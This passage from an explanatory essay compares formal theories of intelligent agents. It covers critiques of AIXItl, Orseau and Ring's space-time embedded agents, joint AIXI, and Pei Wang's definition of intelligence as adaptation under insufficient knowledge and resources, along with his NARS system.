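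Soares concluded that once agents are part of the world, AIXItl is not superior to every other program within $t$ and $l$. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem. In Hutter's model, the environment responds only to a program's actions, so two programs that always act the same way receive the same rewards. In the second game, a cool program and a hot one can both cooperate and still get different rewards. Hutter's definition of a policy's value doesn't work in such a world, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

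Critics replied that the winner of the first game succeeds because its designer knew the rules. Soares had conceded that the winning program is a fixed strategy and hardly a rational agent. A general learner with access to its own code would probably damage itself long before it worked out what Omega wanted, as would any agent that started without detailed knowledge of its world. Other critics said that AIXItl failed because of how it was wired. If its output could write to Rob's registers, and a backup restored it afterwards, it could in principle submit the required program. Soares answered that AIXItl's proven properties might not hold after such a change, since they depend on the assumption that AIXItl will still be running in the next cycle.

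The first reply is fair if the question is which design learns better. It doesn't support the claim that AIXItl beats any other agent within the bounds, because "any other" includes short programs written by people who happened to know the game. The reply is also weaker against the second game, where the successful program needs no special knowledge and only has to cooperate without much computation. That game does depend on an Omega that doesn't adapt, though. AIXItl runs equally hot whether it cooperates or exploits, so its temperature gives no information about its move, and an Omega that noticed this might stop defecting.

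Some of the critics also pointed out that people can't rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat. Soares didn't think this mattered, because an ideal agent should be able to win games that people lose.

### Agents that the world computes

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a more radical change to the model. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can read or alter them, while a separate device still does the agent's computing instantly. They call such an agent space-embedded. They then remove the separate device, so the environment computes the agent along with everything else, which makes the agent space-time embedded.

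The agent then has no separate actions or percepts. Let $s_k$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $k$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each next state under the world's own laws. The only choice is the initial content $s_1$, of at most $n$ bits:

$$s_1^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell(s_1)\le n}V(s_1),\qquad V(s_{1:k-1})=\sum_{s_k}\rho(s_k\mid s_{1:k-1})\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(s_{1:k})+V(s_{1:k})\bigr]$$

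Here $u$ is a utility function chosen by the designers and $\gamma_k$ is the discount weight at time $k$. The formula has no $t$ because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. If the agent takes 800 steps to decide on the lapsing offer, it collects the 10, but if it takes 840 million, the offer has gone, so the formula needs no extra rule for slow decisions.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent is a small patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for every time step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns arrive from outside and may destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect the moving patterns and get out of their way. AIXI can't die in this sense, and Orseau and Ring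 point out that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict that someone might change its source code.

Their paper consists mostly of definitions, but it contains one negative result. If the environment can read the agent's code, no single agent can eventually match every other agent in every environment. For any program, some environment gives that program a reward of 0 in every cycle but gives any other program 1. An agent could escape the earlier diagonal argument by acting differently, but that doesn't help here because the reward depends only on which program the agent is.

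Orseau and Ring admit that they lack a good account of $\rho$, the actual laws of the agent's world, and that for specialised AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more critical in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They think the framework's most extreme version captures all the problems of embedded agents but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. This seems right as far as guiding a designer goes, because the formula defines the best initial program as the one that turns out best, given the world, but doesn't help the designer construct it.

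Agents that can modify themselves in such a world also face problems of self-reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a study by Benja Fallenstein and Soares of an agent that reasons in formal logic and treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. They showed that a naive design can put off an important task forever. Roughly, the agent proves at every step that some later version of itself will do the task, so it waits.

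### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as free choices made from outside the world. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole history, so a single program must account for both actions and percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this obvious change would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

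Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, and the total probability it gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual prior takes the actions as given, so the rule keeps at least a fixed positive weight whatever the agent does. In joint AIXI, a program's weight also depends on how well it predicts the actions, so a program with the right rule for rewards can lose weight relative to others because it predicts the agent's actions poorly.

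However, the proof uses adversarially chosen actions, which joint AIXI might never take. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well when it makes its own choices. They also show that if the universal prior is rescaled to give no probability to histories that stop, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in the limit in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the interaction continues forever. It is still an open question whether anything similar holds for random environments.

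*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction much further, mainly for worlds with several agents. Its agents have beliefs about "universes" that generate both their percepts and their own actions. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies must each cooperate or defect. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will defect if it regards its choice as independent of its copy's, but it can cooperate if it expects its copy to make the same decision.

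The paper proves that such agents converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that the true universe is among those they consider. In this state, each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. The paper also constructs agents that satisfy the condition while considering every computable universe. The construction uses reflective oracles, as does the exact form of AIQI.

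An agent's own code and its likeness to other agents therefore matter in these theories, but its computing time still doesn't. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, an earlier agent built with the same kind of oracle, an excellent approach to embedded agency, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. But they regard it as seriously limited because it assumes unbounded computation. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are idealised in the same way. Given the lapsing offer, they would consult their oracle and accept in time, because the model leaves out the steps needed to compute the oracle's answer.

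## Test the agent against insufficient knowledge and resources

In Hutter's model, AIXItl never runs short of time because the environment waits for each action. Pei Wang thinks anything intelligent normally runs short, and he has made this part of his definition of intelligence since the 1990s. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarizes the definition as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

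Wang arrives at it by contrasting the mind with ordinary computation. To solve a problem by computation, somebody describes it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm for that mapping, and runs the algorithm. This fails if nobody can describe the mapping, if the system has no algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system has. People face such problems all the time and still handle them reasonably well, and he takes "intelligence" to mean this ability.

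In his terms, knowledge is sufficient if the system has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient if the system can carry out that procedure. The van's computer at the junction has a perfect procedure, measuring every route, but doesn't have time to carry it out. If a bridge has closed and nobody has reported it, the computer also lacks knowledge.

### Finite, real-time and open

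Wang derives three requirements from this assumption. An intelligent system must be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks.

Every physical machine is finite, so this requirement would be trivial if Wang didn't also expect the system to manage its own limited capacity. *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of his online book, gives the example of saving a file to a full disk. The computer has finite memory, but the user has to decide what to delete.

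Working in real time means that a task can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that an answer loses value as time passes. Wang contrasts this with an algorithm that takes three seconds. A user who can wait only two seconds gets no answer, and one who waits seven gets the same answer as after three. The online book says that most existing AI systems "work in real time", but a "not" is evidently missing, because the book explains that these systems determine how long they take, which is the opposite of working in real time.

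Openness concerns the content of tasks and information, not their form. A system that reads only English may ignore a message in Finnish, but it should still respond reasonably to an English sentence that contradicts its beliefs or asks for something beyond its skills.

Wang applies these requirements to a system's overall situation, since some individual tasks will always be easy. He anticipates the objection that a system must have had enough knowledge and resources for any task it completes. He answers that the shortage exists when the task arrives, before the system has found a way to deal with it.

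Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to use past experience, whether or not it succeeds. A driver who avoids a street because it was jammed on the last ten mornings is adapting, even if the street is clear today and the detour makes her late. He expects adaptation to beat a fixed routine only in a world that changes moderately. In a static world the routine is simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither works.

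### Bounded resources can still be sufficient

Wang grants that every AI system has bounded resources, but he objects that they are usually "still sufficient" for the goals the system attempts, because it attempts only goals that its resources can cover. For example, a simple calculator with an eight-digit display multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly and shows an error for two six-digit ones. It has very little memory, but always enough for the tasks it accepts.

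For this reason, Wang considers "insufficient" a stricter condition than "bounded". The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality to explain how people decide when they can't consider everything. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but points out that a system could satisfy his idea trivially by accepting only tasks within its range, which a system open to new tasks can't do.

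Wang raises a different objection to Russell's bounded optimality. NARS, the reasoning system he has developed since the 1990s, has to assemble a solution from smaller parts rather than select one program from a given set, and it doesn't know in advance how much time it will have.

This fairly describes the difference between NARS and the letter-sorting machine, which had a list of 40 networks. But it doesn't show that the definition of bounded optimality doesn't apply to NARS, because NARS is a program that runs on a computer. For any given distribution of environments, either some other program on that computer would do better than NARS or none would. Wang could still object to the distribution, since he doubts that anyone can supply one for an open future.

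### AIXItl and the three requirements

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang discusses AIXI but not AIXItl. He objects that AIXI assumes infinite computing resources, and that people don't usually regard "evaluate every possibility and pick the best" as an intelligent method. In his 2011 paper *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*, he claims more generally that minor revisions of traditional models can't produce a model for insufficient resources. AIXItl looks like such a revision, since it keeps AIXI's measure of value and limits the policies, but applying Wang's claim to it is an inference.

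Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues criticise AIXItl by name in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013). They adopt Wang's definition and object that AIXItl's exponential factor prevents it from making timely decisions in interesting real-world settings. They also insist on measuring time with an external clock, so the constant factors that $O$ notation hides count against an agent.

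AIXItl is finite in the sense that it uses a finite amount of memory at any moment. But Wang expects a system's capacity to stay roughly constant, and AIXItl's work tapes can grow in every cycle. A designer could keep capacity constant by fixing the agent's lifetime and supplying all the memory it will need at the start.

AIXItl fails to manage its resources. It gives every program on its list up to $t$ steps in every cycle, including programs whose claimed value has been 0 for ten thousand cycles in a row. It stops programs that reach the limit, but it never adjusts the limit based on experience. Even if one program managed its own $t$ steps well, for example by finding a rough plan first and improving it while time remained, AIXItl would still run all the others.

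AIXItl is real-time in the sense engineers often use, because it always responds within a guaranteed time once its setup is complete. With $l=40$ and $t$ equal to a million, it takes about one second per action on the machine assumed earlier. But it isn't real-time in Wang's sense. If the agent must act within half a second, it has no action ready, and if it has ten seconds, it does no better than after one. Wang's three-second algorithm behaves the same way. If every deadline in its environment is longer than a second, AIXItl will always be on time, but then it has sufficient time.

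Openness is the requirement that AIXItl comes closest to meeting. Hutter places no restriction on what the percepts may contain, and a surprising percept rules out some environment programs. A new task is a new pattern of rewards. However, the proof search fixes the list of policies before the first percept arrives. If no program on the list can support a positive claim for a new task, all the claims are 0 and AIXItl's action is arbitrary, which isn't a reasonable response. The programs can learn, so AIXItl's skills aren't necessarily fixed, but nobody knows which programs would be on the list for realistic bounds.

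Wang also doubts Hutter's assumption that the environment is a computable probability distribution. He says it means that the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. This isn't quite right. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, the first action changes everything that happens afterwards, and only the rule that produces the consequences stays the same. Wang's better point is that computable descriptions of the world in physics don't show that the world itself is computable. Under Wang's assumption, a system has no guarantee that the future will resemble the past, not even a probabilistic one.

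The answer also depends on which task one attributes to AIXItl. If its task is to take the action with the highest claimed value, its knowledge and resources are sufficient, because it has a perfect procedure and, in Hutter's model, always has time to carry it out. If its task is to maximise value under $\xi$, no algorithm can do that for every lifetime, so its resources are insufficient however large its bounds are. But Wang says that a system that acknowledges a shortage without trying to fix it is effectively denying it, and AIXItl divides its time the same way in every cycle.

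Hutter's defenders can point out that AIXItl approaches AIXI's value as the bounds grow, at least for a finite lifetime. Wang says only that a system with limited resources doesn't necessarily converge to one with unlimited resources, so the two statements are compatible. They disagree about how much convergence matters. Steunebrink and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience. Under certain assumptions, it provably converges to the optimal policy, but the proof sets no limit on how long this takes, so another method might find a better solution before a given deadline. Some combinations of such methods with neural networks lose the guarantee but work better on many practical tasks.

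### How NARS shares its time

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) works in repeated cycles. In each cycle, it picks a task and a related belief from its memory, draws whatever conclusions its small rules of inference allow, and puts the results back. Items with a higher priority are more likely to be picked, and picking or storing an item takes about the same time however many items there are. When the memory is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority.

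Suppose a van's computer performs ten inference steps per second and divides them among its tasks in proportion to priority. Choosing a turn at the junction has priority 0.8 and planning tomorrow's round has priority 0.2, so on average the junction gets eight steps per second and the plan gets two. When a warning about a cyclist arrives with priority 1.0, the averages become five for the warning, four for the junction and one for the plan. The computer accepts the new task without having to finish the others first.

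NARS rates a belief with two numbers. If $w$ is the amount of evidence about a statement and $w^{+}$ is the part that supports it, then with the usual setting

$$f=\frac{w^{+}}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+1},\qquad e=c\left(f-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of favourable evidence, and $c$ is the confidence, which rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates. The expectation $e$ combines the two, and NARS can use it to choose between competing answers. Without any evidence, $e$ is one half.

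Suppose the van can go left or right and needs a clear road. The computer considers one item of evidence at a time.

| Latest evidence considered | Expectation that left is clear | Expectation that right is clear | Answer if the van must turn now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trips to the left, three of them clear | 0.70 | 0.50 | left |
| One trip to the right, clear | 0.70 | 0.75 | right |
| A report that the road on the right is blocked | 0.70 | 0.50 | left |

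The van's computer has an answer at every stage, whereas AIXItl would have none until it had run its whole list. But more processing doesn't always improve the answer. If the report is true, the computer's answer after two items is worse than after one. And if the report had a low priority when the memory filled up, the computer would have lost it and sent the van right. Wang accepts losses like this because a system under constant time pressure must neglect some possibilities it knows to be relevant.

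When the same question comes up again, NARS may consider different beliefs and reach a different answer. Wang says in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (2009) that this makes the system more flexible, original and scalable but less predictable. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, he even says that such a process isn't computation. That holds only when the process is described one problem at a time, as he describes it. NARS as a whole still runs on an ordinary computer. If its random choices come from a program rather than a truly random source, it is a computable policy like any other, so the diagonal argument gives an environment in which it earns no reward. Wang excludes such cases by saying that NARS can acquire skills only if its environment isn't too chaotic or adversarial.

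NARS runs on real machines, and people have tried it on practical problems. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a driver warning system developed with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and work with Cisco on detecting anomalies in city data. Both combine NARS with other techniques, so even good results wouldn't show how much NARS itself contributed.

Steunebrink and colleagues want a system to become faster at what it does often. In their example, a person takes ten seconds to tie a shoelace for the first time, and practice might cut this to three, although the learner already knows every step. They compare this to compiling a program, which makes it faster without changing what it does. Their own system, AERA, can compile parts of itself in this way once they have proved useful and reliable, though the evidence for AERA consisted of unpublished preliminary results when the paper appeared.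 AIXItl doesn't get faster with practice, because it runs its whole list every time it repeats a task.

### Should a definition of intelligence mention resources?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They want a definition that doesn't depend on particular senses, goals or hardware. They say that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong", and give Wang's definition as an example of the wrong kind.

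If limited resources are unavoidable, every agent has them and a definition of intelligence needn't mention them. If they aren't, Legg and Hutter argue that it would be odd to call machines unintelligent because somebody had discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing and used it to build them. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

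The argument that a resource limit is superfluous is convincing for the wording of Legg and Hutter's definition. A computer that takes an hour to choose a turn at the junction doesn't achieve its goal, so it gets a lower score without a separate rule about resources. But their formal measure uses AIXI's model of interaction, in which the environment waits, so a slow agent loses nothing. A resource limit would change that measure, so it isn't superfluous there.

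The rat isn't a counterexample to Wang's definition, because he doesn't measure intelligence as ability divided by brain size. The rat and the human both face more tasks than they can handle perfectly, so both can be intelligent by his definition. He thinks the degree of intelligence depends on factors such as how many forms of knowledge a system can acquire and how efficiently it adapts.

The powerful machine is a harder case. Wang says that when a system has sufficient knowledge and resources for a problem, "computation" is enough and the word "intelligence" adds little. He therefore thinks it fair that people stop calling a problem an AI problem once someone has solved it. It follows that an intelligent system could stop being intelligent if it were given enough extra memory and speed for the same tasks, even though it did everything at least as well as before. Legg and Hutter find this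 odd, and many people would agree.

In an open world, however, more power may not end the shortage for long. A computer that can just manage to measure every route through sixty towns would need sixty times as much power to do the same for sixty-one. Wang's definition of intelligence therefore excludes a powerful machine only if its tasks never exceed its resources.

Wang's published replies are less persuasive than this. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he says that, as far as he knows, all intelligence tests have an explicit or implicit time limit. This supports counting speed, but Legg and Hutter could do that by including deadlines in the environments. In *Intelligence under restriction*, he says that a theory may simplify its subject but must not ignore a defining feature of it, and he considers limited resources a defining feature of intelligence. Legg and Hutter deny that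 limited resources are a defining feature, so the reply assumes what is in dispute.

Wang judges Legg and Hutter's definition by four criteria borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires its exactness and simplicity but has doubts about its similarity to ordinary usage and its fruitfulness. He doesn't claim that it is wrong. On this view, the two sides are choosing a research goal as much as describing a fact.

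In their commentary on Wang's paper, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) take a middle position. They accept much of his definition but want task success to count slightly more, as it does when we call animals or human experts intelligent. The driver example shows why this might help. If her detours made her late every day, Wang could still call each one adaptive at the time she chose it, but most people would want to know why they kept failing.

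### What does "does its best" mean?

In the abstract of his 2011 paper, Wang says that an intelligent system "does its best" when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Calling something the best normally requires a set of alternatives and a way to score them. Hutter's theorem specifies both, as does Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, but Wang provides neither.

His reason is that no solution can be absolutely correct or optimal if the future may differ from the past in any way and the system has no time to consider every possibility. He still insists that strategies using the system's experience are better than those ignoring it.

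But many strategies use experience, and the definition doesn't rank them. In the junction example, the computer would turn right if it had to answer after two items of evidence. That may be the best answer given that evidence, but with different priorities it would have considered the report earlier and gone left. Whether the system did its best therefore depends on whether it set its priorities well. No theorem shows that the rule NARS uses to set them is the best, or even close to the best, for its hardware. Since adaptation counts as an attempt, a bad result doesn't show that the rule was poor.

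In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) proposes comparing such systems by separating a system's skill at time $t$, $S(t)$, from the rate at which that skill changes, $S'(t)$. A conventional program's skill stays the same, so its rate of change is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. A system like NARS keeps improving, at a rate Wang treats as roughly constant. He considers $S'(t)$ closer than $S(t)$ to what people mean by intelligence.

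Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 on a test today and 90 again in ten days, while system B scores 10 today and 50 in ten days. A is more skilled, but B is more intelligent by this measure because it improves by 4 points a day and A doesn't improve. At that rate, B would reach 100 after 22.5 days, and its measured rate would then fall to zero even if nothing about B had changed. A constant rate of improvement therefore requires a test with no maximum score, which Wang doesn't provide.

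AIXItl would not necessarily do badly on such a test. Wang's conventional program returns to the same state after each run, but AIXItl retains its history, and the programs on its list keep their work tapes. Its skill can therefore grow with experience, at a rate that depends on the tasks in the test and on the bounds. AIXItl's computing time affects the measure only if the test counts it.

Wang expects only a partial order among versions of NARS, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. One version might use its time better than another on some tasks and worse on others, which would give it a different "personality" but roughly the same intelligence. Hutter's order of claims is also partial, but Wang has no result for NARS comparable to Hutter's theorem.

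He sees some overlap with a measure proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. But he considers Chollet's visual puzzles too specific for NARS. He thinks every test introduces some bias through its choice of problems, so a single test can provide only inconclusive evidence.

Steunebrink and colleagues set a threshold for each resource, such as a deadline or an energy budget, and count a goal as failed if the machine crosses any of them. Within the thresholds, using less is better. This would allow a fair test of two systems on the same goal, although someone still has to choose the goals and thresholds.

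Wang rejects any common measure of intelligence for systems built on very different definitions, which would rule out ranking NARS against AIXItl. He allows comparisons of skill at a particular task. One could, for instance, run both systems on the same computer and give them the offer that lapses after 1,000 steps. With the bounds in the earlier example, AIXItl would earn nothing. NARS could respond before the deadline, but nobody has proved that it would accept.
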